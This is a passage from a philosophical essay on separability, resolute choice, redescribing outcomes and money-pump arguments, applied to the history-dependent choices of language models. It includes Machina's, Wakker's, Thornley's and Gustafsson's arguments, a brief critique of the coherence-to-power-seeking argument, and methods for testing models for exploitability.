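The mother violates betweenness, since she is indifferent between the children but strictly prefers the toss. Gul and Lantto attribute her preference to fairness in sharing something indivisible, and suggest that it may matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk. But their condition allows Machina's agent to gamble in the game. After the agent gets through the draw, its options are much better than a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, so it has gained something and the condition doesn't apply.

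This kind of agent has the practical difficulty of keeping track of much more than what has happened to it. Wakker (1997) points out in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* that the agent's present choice depends on everything that might have happened earlier but didn't. According to Wakker, Machina answers that the effect of risks from long ago may fade.

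Wakker argues that even choices the agent never got to make can matter. In his example, the agent is equally likely to face either of two choices. At the first, it can take one of three options: a 50 per cent chance of 112 dollars, a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, or 40 dollars for sure. At the second, it can take a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars or 40 dollars for sure. The agent ranks complete plans by a common alternative to expected utility that gives extra weight to certainty. By this ranking, the best plan is to try for 112 dollars at the first choice and 100 dollars at the second.

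Suppose the 112-dollar option is removed and the agent arrives at the first choice. If it would have gambled at the other choice, it prefers the 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars here. If it would have taken the sure 40 dollars there, it prefers the sure 40 here too, because this completes a plan that guarantees 40 dollars. Wakker thinks the agent should work out the best complete plan again without the missing option, which leads it to take the 40 dollars. A language model could do this only if its transcript described the choice it never reached or contained enough information to reconstruct it.

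### The same requirement in reinforcement learning

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when pursuing a goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. They treat goals as preferences over whole histories of observations and actions, and state a requirement they call sequential consistency:

h·A ≻ h·B exactly when C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B].

Here h is a history up to some point, and h·A is that history followed by A. C is a probability distribution over complete histories, and C[h → A] is the same distribution with A in place of whatever followed h. The preference between two ways of continuing h must therefore be the same whether h is certain or one of several possibilities. The common-ratio preferences violate this, because the agent prefers the sure 3,000 when getting through the draw is certain but prefers the gamble when the chance of getting through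 is 25 per cent.

This condition is the part of separability that concerns branches no longer open, stated in terms of histories. Independence implies it, but Bowling and colleagues consider it much harder to reject than independence. Machina's argument is nevertheless a reason to reject it. Bowling and colleagues also note that the condition is violated by a common way of giving an agent several objectives, which is to have it maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of a second above some limit. How much of the second reward the agent may sacrifice on one branch then depends on what it would have done on the others.

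Sequential consistency still allows an agent to care about what actually happened, because the same h appears on both sides. A model that minds paying for a ticket it once had for free could still be sequentially consistent. Ruling out such preferences requires what Bowling and colleagues call the memoryless axiom, under which adding the same first step to two histories never changes which one the agent prefers.

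One of their examples shows how the actual past can matter to an agent that is following its plan. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total reward strongly enough, its best plan is to choose the value it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. So if it received 1, it turns down another. An observer who saw only the second choice would think the agent had given up a reward for no reason.

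### Resolute choice

Machina's agent still wants to gamble after the draw, so it can keep its plan by following its present preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent can also keep a plan when its present preferences, taken alone, favour departing from it. He called this resolute choice. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the sirens without being tied to the mast, however much he wanted to stay.

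Wakker sets out the procedure in four steps. The agent lists the available plans, works out the overall odds of each outcome under each plan, picks the plan with the best odds, and follows it to the end. In the game, the agent compares a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and gambles if it gets the chance. Lotito treats Machina's agent and the resolute agent as the same kind of agent because they make the same choices, but their reasons differ. The resolute agent would take the 3,000 if it considered only what lay ahead, and it gambles because it resolved to.

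McClennen's main argument is that an agent can do better by its own standards if its earlier and later selves cooperate. An example in Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) shows what can happen when they don't. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent dislikes bets with unknown odds. It can take a direct bet, which pays 1 dollar for certain and another 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the 100 is exactly one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow. (Jaffray uses an arbitrarily small amount instead of the dollar.)

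Alternatively, the agent can wait for the coin to land and then choose a bet. It can bet on black after heads or yellow after tails, and either bet pays 2 dollars for certain and another 100 if the colour comes up. After either result, it can instead bet on red, which pays 100 dollars if red comes up and nothing otherwise. A plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails pays exactly 1 dollar more than the direct bet, whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, the chance that the planned colour will come up is unknown, so the agent would switch to red.

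A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it treats waiting as a one-in-three chance of 100 dollars. It takes the direct bet instead, which offers the same chance and an extra dollar, and passes up a plan that would certainly have paid more. A resolute agent waits and follows that plan.

The usual objection is that the later self has no reason to cooperate. After the draw in our game, the agent can have 3,000 dollars for certain and prefers that to the gamble. The plan was attractive because of the odds before the draw, and those odds no longer affect what the agent can get. Etchart-Vincent connects this objection with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a fortune if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid. By the time you would drink, you have already won or lost the money,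 so you have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, it's hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Gustafsson also sides with separability.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that people do keep resolutions, and give reasons why they can. Jaffray notes that a person's successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier than between strangers. Etchart-Vincent cites the psychologist George Ainslie, who holds that people make private rules and keep them because a single violation would set a precedent for more. She nevertheless concludes, from the little laboratory evidence available in 2002, that people appear to be separable more often than dynamically consistent.

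The argument from precedent is that breaking a plan now will make later plans harder to keep. This supports resolute choice less than it seems to, because the agent can still affect that consequence, and a fully separable agent could take account of it too. If the game is played only once and no later plan depends on it, there is no precedent to protect, and the resolute agent has to gamble simply because it planned to. For a language model, a precedent also has to be in the transcript.

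## How far past events may be counted into what is chosen

One could defend the model with the tickets by arguing that it never faced the same options twice. If paying a dollar to recover a ticket it gave away is a different outcome from paying a dollar for one it never had, the model can consistently accept one and decline the other.

But this defence can be made for every pair of transcripts. If the user misspells a word in one chat, having A minus a dollar after the misspelled message could be a different outcome from having it after a correctly spelled one. If every difference in history can make the outcome different, no choice could be inconsistent.

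### A utility function for any behaviour

A short construction turns this worry into a proof. Take any policy that always makes the same choice after the same history. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step, and any policy that ever acts differently collects less. So whatever the policy does, it maximises its total utility.

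This version works only if the agent can't change how many steps there are. In the ticket case, the user stops making offers after a refusal. A model might refuse the first offer but be disposed to accept the second and third if it got them. By refusing, it scores 1 and the series ends. If it accepted the first offer, it would score 0 for that choice and 1 for each of the next two, for a total of 2. The utility function therefore ranks accepting the first offer above refusing it, even though the model refuses. The remedy is to score only complete histories, giving 1 to every history the policy can produce and 0 to all others.

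Language models usually sample their replies, which weakens the result. If a model accepts the third offer in 20 per cent of runs, it can produce both the history where it accepts and the one where it declines, so both score 1, and accepting in 70 per cent of runs would be just as good. No other utility function over histories would make 20 per cent the only best rate either. Expected utility is the average of the two histories' utilities, weighted by how often each occurs, so a mixture can be best only if both histories are equally good, and then every rate is equally good. The construction shows that the model's behaviour is allowed, but it can't explain why the model accepts more often in one chat than in the other.

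AI safety researchers have used the construction against an argument for expecting danger from advanced AI. The argument is that a very capable system would not leave itself open to certain losses, so it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in the world and seek power to achieve them. The construction undermines the last step, because a robot that only twitches at random also maximises some utility function over histories, and it has no use for power. The argument therefore needs a separate premise, that the system cares about how the world turns out. There may well be good grounds for that premise, such as the fact that developers train their systems to achieve results, but they have to come from how people build AI, since theorems about consistency don't provide them.

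AI Impacts, a research group, says the twitching agent may be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories. It compares the agent to an airline customer who isn't worried when the airline claims to have money-pumped them. Someone who flies out and back has paid to end up where they started, but they wanted the trip.

### Whole histories or conditions at one time

Whether the passenger differs from the coffee drinker who pays to get back the cup she started with depends on what preferences are about. On one view, they are strictly about complete histories of the world, and "I prefer A to B" is shorthand that leaves out the details the speaker is indifferent to. Critics point out that nobody chooses between two complete histories. They also worry that this view makes money pumps incoherent, because money pumps require an agent to have the same preferences from one trade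 to the next.

Defenders of the view can answer by grouping histories. Suppose the concerts are on Saturday, and a ticket holder cares only about which one she hears and how much money she has left. All the histories in which she hears A and has 99 dollars left then count as one outcome, however many swaps she made during the week. If she started with A and 100 dollars and ends with A and 99, she is worse off by her own standards than if she had refused every offer.

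This works only if the trades themselves don't change what she prefers. That is true of the ticket holder but not of the passenger, who is paying for the flights. So money pumps can still work when preferences are over whole histories, but only with an extra assumption about what the agent cares about. That assumption is what is in dispute for the model with the tickets. Its lower acceptance rate in the long chat could mean that the earlier swaps matter to it, and we can't rule this out just by describing its options as B or A minus a dollar.

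### Limits on redescription

In 1952 the economist Paul Samuelson remarked that if he answered every falsified axiom by moving to "a space of still higher dimensions", people could fairly call his theories irrefutable and meaningless. Several writers have since proposed limits on which differences between outcomes may count, and *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016) reviews them. Maurice Allais allowed only differences in money, Machina allowed physically observable differences, and Amartya Sen allowed anything in the world outside the agent's mind. Faria considers all three too strict. But for language models, Machina's and Sen's limits would exclude almost nothing, because any two transcripts differ physically, even if only by a comma.

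Philip Pettit proposed that outcomes differ only if they differ in properties the agent is concerned about. That seems right in principle, but it's hard to apply to a language model when the main evidence of its concerns is the choices we are trying to explain.

Faria thinks the most defensible limit comes from the philosopher John Broome. Under his rule, a difference between two outcomes counts exactly when a rational agent could prefer one of them because of it. A misspelling in the user's first message presumably doesn't count, so an agent whose choices depend on one can't defend them as consistent by including the misspelling in the outcome. Paying to recover something you recently had for free probably does count, since a reasonable person might mind it.

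The drawback of Broome's rule is that we have to know which preferences are rational before we can test any choices for consistency. Two people who disagree about whether it is rational to mind paying for a ticket one used to own will also disagree about whether the model was inconsistent, and no axiom will resolve their disagreement.

Broome's rule is also harder to apply to a model than to a person. To explain how something that might have happened can affect the value of what did happen, he appeals mainly to feelings the agent has in the actual outcome, such as anxiety or disappointment. We have no independent evidence that the model with the tickets has such feelings.

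Fairness is different, because giving someone no chance can be wrong regardless of how anyone feels. Broome, who proposed the rule, at first counted unfairness as part of the outcome anyway. He compared it to the flammability of a ship that never burns, which is a real property even though it concerns only what could have happened. He later changed his mind, so even he has given both answers in cases like Machina's example of the mother with the treat.

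### What finer outcomes cost

Faria develops her own objections around a problem that Allais published in 1953. It involves two choices, each based on a lottery with 100 tickets. The first is between 1 million for certain and a gamble in which 89 tickets pay 1 million, ten pay 5 million and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 11 tickets pay 1 million and one in which ten tickets pay 5 million. In both of these gambles, the other tickets pay nothing. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and try for 5 million in the second.

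As with the common-ratio effect, no utilities for amounts of money can produce both choices. The conflict disappears if a million received for certain is a different and better outcome than a million received by luck.

Faria's first objection to this solution is technical. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences, assumes that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If we explain the first choice by including the anxiety of not knowing the result in the gamble's outcomes, the agent must also be able to rank an option that gives a million plus this anxiety whatever happens, even though that option would leave nothing to be anxious about. Broome admits the difficulty but replies that the formula for expected utility doesn't imply Savage's assumption, so the formula could be true even if the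 assumption is false. As Faria notes, Broome doesn't prove that the theorem holds without this assumption.

Outcomes that include a model's history raise a similar problem. If "A minus a dollar after giving up A" and "A minus a dollar without ever having had A" are different outcomes, no user can ask the model to choose between them, because a single transcript can't both contain the swap in which the model gave up A and lack it. We could say that the model prefers one outcome to the other, but no actual choice would test that claim directly.

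She also argues that redescription puts information in the wrong place. The utility function is supposed to record what an agent wants, and an agent who values certainty wants something different from an agent who doesn't. Redescription can instead give them the same utility function and attribute the difference to the outcomes they perceive. Faria and the philosopher Lara Buchak both argue that redescription also makes prediction harder. If each situation has its own outcomes, we can learn little from someone's choices in one situation about what they will do in a similar one. This seems to be Faria's most serious objection for language models, since people who study a model's choices usually want to know what it will do with a new transcript.

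Her final objection is about hope. Someone might prefer to learn an election result later so that they can keep hoping in the meantime. Faria believes that counting hope as a consequence changes what hope is and gives us a bleaker picture of ourselves. Even if that's true, it is hard to see why it would make the theory wrong. She doesn't claim to have refuted redescription in general. For cases like hope, she would rather keep outcomes simple and add the time at which uncertainty ends to the model separately.

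### Is security an end or a means?

People who take the sure million might want security for its own sake, or they might think that playing safe is a sensible way to get money. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, argues that much of the debate about separability depends on this difference. A prospect, in her terms, is the set of outcomes an option would give in each possible state of the world. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are. The question is therefore whether an agent's ends include its attitudes to prospects or concern only outcomes.

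If an agent's attitudes to prospects count among its ends, an agent who badly wants security may take a certain 10 dollars over an option that pays either 11 or 12. It gets less money whatever happens, but it gets the security it wanted, so we can't call the choice instrumentally irrational. If we can't object even to that, we can hardly object to an agent who plans to gamble and then takes the sure money after a lucky draw, since at each point it chooses the prospect it wants most.

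Now suppose that only outcomes count. Thoma imagines an agent, Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and makes the second choice in two stages. If one of the 89 tickets that pay nothing under either option comes up, the game ends. Otherwise she chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. Beforehand, she wants to gamble but foresees that she will take the sure million, so she pays a small fee to bind herself to gambling. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with less than if she had kept the fee and gambled anyway, which is a fault by the standard of outcomes alone.

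But Frieda can avoid the fault without adopting separable preferences. If only outcomes are ends, instrumental rationality leaves her considerable freedom about risk. Thoma's Cookie Monster, for example, cares only about how many cookies it eats. It can keep 40 cookies or trade them for a coin toss that might win it 100, and neither choice clearly serves its end better, although trading 99 cookies for the same toss would be unreasonable. Similarly, Frieda can decline to pay the fee and then gamble, even though she would prefer the sure million at that point. Thoma concludes that separability isn't a general requirement of instrumental rationality on either view.

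She also considers whether expected utility theory could be rescued by writing the whole prospect into the description of each outcome. She objects that this misdescribes what people care about and multiplies outcomes until the theory can barely constrain choice. She thinks there should be a limit, but doesn't try to say where it lies.

A user can assign a language model its ends, so we don't always have to infer them from its behaviour. If the user tells the model to finish with as much money as possible, final money is the end. The model still has some freedom about how much risk to take, as in the Cookie Monster's case, but money already spent has no value under that instruction.

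### A model that keeps funding a failed project

Suppose a user gives a model $150,000 to manage and tells it that its only goal is to end with as much money as possible. The model spends $100,000 developing a product. The user then tells it that completing the product is certain to cost the remaining $50,000, and that the product is certain to sell for $40,000. The model would end with $50,000 if it stopped, but only $40,000 if it completed the product. It completes the product. In a new chat, where it starts with $50,000 and can pay to complete the same unfinished product on the same terms, it declines.

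The model chooses differently because the long transcript describes the earlier spending. We could write a utility function that ranks completing the product above abandoning it after spending 100,000. But the goal the user assigned gives past spending no value, and 40,000 is less than 50,000 whatever was spent before. Broome's rule might permit the redescription, since a reasonable person could dislike leaving work unfinished, but the user's instruction excludes it. The instruction is therefore stricter than Broome's rule in this case, and much easier to apply.

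A model with an assigned goal should still consider the past, because it can carry information about what is to come. If the user's figures had been rough estimates, the fact that the first 100,000 bought less progress than planned would be a reason to expect further overruns. The earlier spending could also be a reason to expect lower costs, for example if it had paid for machinery that makes the rest of the work cheaper. In our case, the user has given exact figures for everything still to come, so the earlier spending provides no further information.

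History can also matter to the goal itself. If the user had told the model to honour its agreements, a promise to a supplier would be a reason to continue even at a loss. Fairness can work the same way. Bradley and Stefánsson explain a preference like that of Machina's mother by supposing that a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good, so giving each person a half-chance has value that the final result doesn't show. They hold that rationality permits but doesn't require this preference, and leave open whether to count the chances as part of the outcomes or give up the axiom that the preference violates. A model told to allocate a place fairly can therefore have a good reason to stand by the result of an earlier toss.

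History can also influence the choice without adding relevant information. The long transcript may contain several replies in which the model praised the project, and these may make another favourable reply more likely even though they contain nothing new about the money. Only this kind of influence can be a fault, and it isn't always one. If stopping and completing the project both left 50,000, they would meet the assigned goal equally well, and the user would lose nothing if the model chose between them based on an old remark.

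The same line of text can play several of these roles at once. If estimates of future costs are rough, a record of past spending would help the model refine them, but it might also make the model favour continuing more than the information justifies. We would then have to work out how much the information should change the choice and compare that with how much the choice actually changes.

### When a redescription has content

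Someone might still say that the model cares about not wasting what it has spent. This could be a good account of its behaviour, even though the user assigned a different goal. The construction with utilities of 1 and 0 is empty because we assign the utilities after seeing the choices, so it fits any choices the model makes. A claim about waste has content only if some further choice could contradict it.

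Researchers have to fix the state summary (the features of the transcript that are supposed to matter) before they collect the data. Suppose they choose G, the gain from completing the project in thousands of dollars, and S, the amount already spent. If they can add another feature after seeing the results, such as whether the model had called the project promising, they can always find a summary that fits.

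The account also needs few adjustable numbers. If p is the probability that the model pays for completion, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bG + cS.

The same three numbers, a, b and c, have to cover every combination of gains and past spending. A table with a separate probability for each combination of ten gains and ten levels of spending would have a hundred adjustable numbers and could fit any results. The number c is zero if past spending has no influence on the model, and positive if the model acts to avoid waste.

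Suppose the estimates are a = 0, b = 0.1 and c = 0.02. In the failed project, G is −10 and S is 100, so the right-hand side is 1 and the model pays for completion in about 73 per cent of runs. With no past spending, the right-hand side would be −1 and the rate about 27 per cent. For a project with the same loss and 50,000 already spent, the formula predicts 50 per cent. Researchers can check this prediction on transcripts they didn't use for the estimates, preferably about other kinds of project. The utility function over histories can't predict the choice in a new transcript, because nobody can assign the 1 and the 0 until they know what the policy chooses there.

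The prediction should also hold under changes that affect neither the supposed concern nor the assigned goal, such as renaming the project, correcting a misspelling, or writing the amounts in words instead of figures. If c falls to zero when the amounts are in words, the model was probably responding to how the numbers were written, and calling this a concern about waste would be misleading.

A user can use a redescription that passes these tests to predict what the model will do. But it doesn't justify the choice to a user who asked only for money, because the project still leaves them with 40,000 dollars when they could have had 50,000.

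## Money pumps inside one conversation

Suppose a researcher tests the model with the tickets in three kinds of new chat. In the first, it holds A and swaps it for C in 90 per cent of runs. In the second, it holds C and swaps it for B in 90 per cent of runs. In the third, it holds B and pays a dollar to swap it for A in 70 per cent of runs. These choices form a cycle, so she predicts that a trader who makes the same three offers in one conversation will get the dollar more than half the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567).

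But at the end of the long chat, the model accepts the third offer in only 20 per cent of runs. Even if the first swap has no effect on its answer to the second offer, the trader gets the dollar in about 16 per cent of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162). The researcher measured the cycle correctly, but her prediction failed because she assumed that having the earlier trades in the transcript wouldn't change the model's answers.

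### The stability assumption

A standard money pump needs three preferences that form a cycle, offers in the right order, and a fee small enough that the agent will pay it. It also needs stability, which means the agent answers each offer in the series as it would if that offer came alone.

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the transcripts of the three new chats, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ the transcripts when the same offers arrive in one conversation. The researcher estimated π(accept | s₃), but whether the trader gets the dollar depends on π(accept | h₃). A policy can assign any acceptance probability to any transcript, so a cycle in the short chats doesn't imply that the model will accept the third trade after making the first two. The short chats may still be good evidence about the long one, but the researcher would have to test that. If the trader describes the whole series before the first offer, as a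 money pump in the strict sense requires, h₁ also differs from s₁, and the researcher hasn't measured any of the three probabilities the trader needs.

To make his ideal agents stable, Gustafsson stipulates that their preferences don't change during the series and assumes separability. A LessWrong question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks whether that assumption is unrealistic, and one reply says it is. Whether a language model is memoryless depends on what we count as the state. It is memoryless if the state is the full transcript, but the money pump requires it to be memoryless when the state is only the ticket it holds and the offers still to come.

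Money pumps against agents with foresight also require stable preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker pays at the first offer because she predicts that she would still swap A for C after refusing two offers. If those refusals would change her answer, she has no reason to pay.

### Thornley's rule and a cycle

An agent can escape a money pump by letting its choices depend on what it has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) suggests one such rule, which is never to choose an option that you strictly disprefer to something you turned down earlier. He proposed it for agents that can't compare some of their options, but we first apply it to a cycle.

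Suppose the coffee drinker, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, follows the rule. She starts with A and swaps it for C, so she has turned down A. The trader then offers B for C. The rule forbids B, because she prefers A to B, but it allows C, because she prefers C to A. She keeps C, so the trader never gets to make the offer with the fee.

She could also have stopped at C by reasoning backwards. But the rule forbids B even if she knows that no third offer is coming. She is then choosing only between B and C, and she has to keep C although she prefers B.

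The rule also defeats the Upfront Money Pump, in which the trader offers first A⁻, then B, then C in exchange for A. Once she has refused A⁻, she can't take B, because she prefers A⁻ to B, and once she has refused B, she can't take C, because she prefers B to C. She can foresee this at the first offer, so she refuses to pay and keeps A. Again she has to act against a preference, turning down C at the last offer although she prefers it to A.

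If her preferences are cyclic, the rule can forbid every option she has. In the standard series, she ends up with C after turning down A and B. If the trader then offers A⁻ for C, the rule forbids A⁻ because she prefers A to it, and forbids C because she prefers B to it.

### Why incomplete preferences are different

Thornley claims that the rule never creates such a conflict for agents whose preferences are merely incomplete. Expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. When an agent does neither, philosophers call it a preferential gap. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

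Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. A trader offers B for A, then A⁻ for B. Neither swap goes against a preference, so the agent might accept both and end up with the original egg and a dollar less. Under the rule, the agent won't take A⁻ after giving up A, so it keeps the album. This goes against no preference, because the agent doesn't prefer A⁻ to the album.

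To show that this holds generally, Thornley assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards, and has transitive strict preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose the rule made it choose C over B although it preferred B. The rule could forbid B only because the agent had turned down an option A that it preferred to B. By transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A when it could.

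This proof fails for the coffee drinker at the step from B to C. She prefers A to B and B to C, but she also prefers C to A. When she gives up A, she can foresee ending with C, which she likes better, so foresight doesn't stop her from reaching the choice where the rule conflicts with her preference.

Gustafsson also has a stronger pump for agents with gaps. The agent starts with A and can pay a dollar at once, leaving it with A⁻. If it refuses, it can take A⁻⁻, which is A minus two dollars. If it refuses that, it can take B, and if it refuses B, it must choose between A and B⁻, which is B minus a dollar. Gustafsson argues that a cautious agent would take B rather than face the last choice, where it might end up with B⁻. When offered A⁻⁻, it would therefore be choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. Because it has a gap between them, it might take A⁻⁻, so it pays the first dollar to avoid that risk.

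Thornley points out that his rule defeats this pump too. An agent that has refused A⁻ won't take A⁻⁻, and an agent that has refused B won't take B⁻, so it can refuse every offer and keep A.

He compares this with a simpler rule from John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. Under Wentworth's rule, the agent has to remember only what it currently holds, whereas Thornley's requires a record of everything the agent has turned down. But Wentworth's rule can make an agent miss a free gain. If the agent could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

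Thornley also describes a test for gaps. The tester offers an agent A or B and, if it picks A, lets it swap A for B. If the agent swaps, the tester offers to trade it A plus a dollar for B. An indifferent agent will accept this last offer, so a refusal reveals a gap. Applied to a language model, the test assumes that the model's preferences stay the same during the conversation. But a model that is indifferent in a new chat might refuse the last offer because its transcript shows that it has already changed its mind once.

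### Does a lost option give a reason?

Replying to Thornley in the comments on the post, Gustafsson classes the rule as a form of resolute choice and objects that an agent who holds the album has no reason to rule out A⁻. The agent has already given up A, and it doesn't prefer the album to A⁻. In his book, he calls the lost option a sunk cost. If the agent ends up with A⁻, the choice it should regret is giving up A. He adds that the wish to avoid these pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

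Thornley is willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse A⁻, and claims only that advanced artificial agents might refuse it anyway. Gustafsson's separability is about which choices are rational, but people who predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences need to assume something about behaviour, namely that how an AI chooses won't depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. Thornley finds this assumption implausible, since his rule protects an agent with gaps in its preferences without making it act against them. He also expects that such agents could remember their past decisions better than people do.

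Thornley is right to reject the premise about behaviour for language models, because their choice probabilities can differ between any two transcripts. But his rule requires one particular kind of dependence on the past. A model that is more likely to accept an offer after accepting two others also violates separability, and it is easier to money-pump.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

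A resolute coffee drinker could end up with A by planning at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to the plan. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how someone could do this and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps.

She might keep A at the last offer although she prefers C. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences between final outcomes are supposed to cover everything she cares about. A defender might reply that following the plan leaves her better off than never having made it. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to make the plan, but by the last offer the alternative to following it is C, which she prefers.

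She might instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants C. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, since she had to give up her cyclic preferences to escape. Or the plan might leave her unable to accept the later offers, but this seems false, because people can break their plans. He also objects that both accounts add an option to the original problem, since she can now change her preferences or bind herself at the first offer. The trader could then make that option so costly that she would reject it.

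She might instead care about keeping to her plans or about not being money-pumped. Some philosophers treat this as a second-order preference that overrides her ordinary ones. Gustafsson replies that if she cares about it, it belongs among her ordinary preferences, and her outcomes have to include how she reached them. He accepts this in some cases, and thinks Machina's mother is rational because a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly. But he thinks it is irrational to mind being money-pumped for its own sake. At the last offer of the standard pump, the drinker can no longer have A for free, so he thinks it shouldn't matter to her that she once could.

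In the Upfront Money Pump, she has to decide whether to pay while A is still available, so his argument needs a further step. If she refuses A⁻, no later choice can leave her money-pumped, so her dislike of being pumped won't affect those choices and she will take B. Since she can foresee this, she should treat A as unavailable and compare A⁻ with B.

On the remaining account, she keeps to a plan as long as she doesn't prefer to break it. This can't protect her from the Upfront Money Pump, where she does prefer to break the plan, but it fits Thornley's agent with the egg and the album. Gustafsson's objection is much weaker here. He argues that breaking the plan wouldn't be irrational, so rationality doesn't require the agent to keep it. But the agent is still free to keep the plan, and loses nothing if it does.

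*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, objects that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice relies on separability. This is a fair reply to his points about sunk costs, because someone who thinks a past plan can be a reason to act won't agree that the reason disappears once the other options are gone. But the reply doesn't help an agent that escapes by changing its preferences, because it no longer has the cyclic preferences it was supposed to defend.

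Another possible answer is that some requirements of rationality apply to a series of choices as a whole. Thoma (2024), discussing Chrisoula Andreou's work on cyclic preferences, argues that if we accept such requirements, a theory based on the agent's own preferences can make more progress on these cases. Gustafsson holds that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice, because otherwise the requirement could never guide the agent, who can act only at particular moments. The requirement could guide the agent by making the last trade irrational. But then whether that trade is rational would depend on earlier trades the agent can no longer undo, which separability rules out, so this answer also depends on whether we accept separability.

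His objection about costly options is weaker for language models, because training fixes a model's policy before the conversation begins. If that policy declines the third offer after two swaps, the model doesn't need to bind itself at the first offer, so the trader can't charge it for doing so.

It is also hard to tell which of the six accounts describes a model. If a model declines to buy A back, it may be acting against its preference, the earlier swaps may have changed its preference, or it may care that it once held A. Gustafsson objects to each of these for a different reason, but all three could produce the same choice probabilities and the same gain for the trader.

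### A pump that assumes less about the agent

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a money pump that works on agents who care whether they know the odds. It doesn't need a cycle or a gap in the agents' preferences.

Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each. An agent would rather bet 100 dollars on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and it also prefers the known urn when betting on black.

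Now suppose it is about to learn whether the two balls have the same colour. If they do, a bet on red from one urn pays exactly when a bet on red from the other does, so the two bets are equally good. If they don't, red from the known urn pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and the reverse. That leaves only two distinct bets, and we can suppose that the agent is indifferent between them. Whatever it learns, then, it will no longer prefer the known urn, although it does now. (If it prefers one of the two bets, the reasoning still works, either for the bets on red or for the bets on black.)

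The agent starts with the bet on red from the known urn, minus a cent. It can pay a second cent to keep this bet and receive no further offers. Otherwise, it will learn whether the colours match and can then swap its bet for red from the unknown urn, with no cent deducted. Once it had learned this, it would swap to save the cent. But before learning it, the agent prefers the known urn at a cost of two cents to the unknown urn for free. So it pays the second cent, although it could have kept its bet without paying it by refusing every offer.

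Elga and Gustafsson don't assume any particular theory of how the agent handles unknown odds. They need the agent to choose rationally only at points it can reach without making a mistake. Unlike many arguments by backward reasoning, theirs doesn't assume that the agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

But they still need separability, the assumption that once an agent has learned something, its preferences ignore every possibility this rules out. Machina's agent violates separability because it still takes account of risks it has already survived. They also assume that the agent follows its new preferences after the news, whatever it turned down earlier. A resolute agent could refuse to pay, hear whether the colours match and keep its original bet without losing anything. They mention resolute choice only in two footnotes, one of which cites earlier defences of it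 and criticisms such as Gustafsson's. Their argument therefore shows that a wider range of preferences can be money-pumped, but it gives someone who rejects separability no new reason to accept it.

### Searching for a losing conversation

A trader can get the dollar without settling any of this, as long as some series of messages would lead the model to hand it over. A policy is exploitable if a model following it would actually accept a series of offers that is certain to leave the model, or whoever it acts for, worse off than declining them all.

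Let f be the trader's strategy, which gives the next message for every transcript so far, and let V be the value of the tickets and money in an account whose terms we fix beforehand. The trader looks for an f that, in every conversation f and the model's policy π can produce, leaves V lower than it would have been without any trades. Models usually sample their replies, so a loss is rarely certain in this sense. In practice, we would estimate how likely a loss is and how large it is on average.

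Because replies are random, the trader can also succeed by repeating an offer the model has refused. Suppose the model accepts the third offer 20 per cent of the time, and the trader can make that offer up to ten times. If refusals have no effect on later replies, the trader gets the dollar in about 89 per cent of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the first refusal lowers the acceptance rate to 5 per cent for the other nine attempts, the figure is about 50 per cent. If repeated requests raise the acceptance rate, the figure could be higher than 89 per cent.

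The trader also takes some risk. If the model stops after the first swap, the trader has only exchanged C for A, which may be a bad deal. Gustafsson makes a similar point about pumps that an agent may leave halfway.

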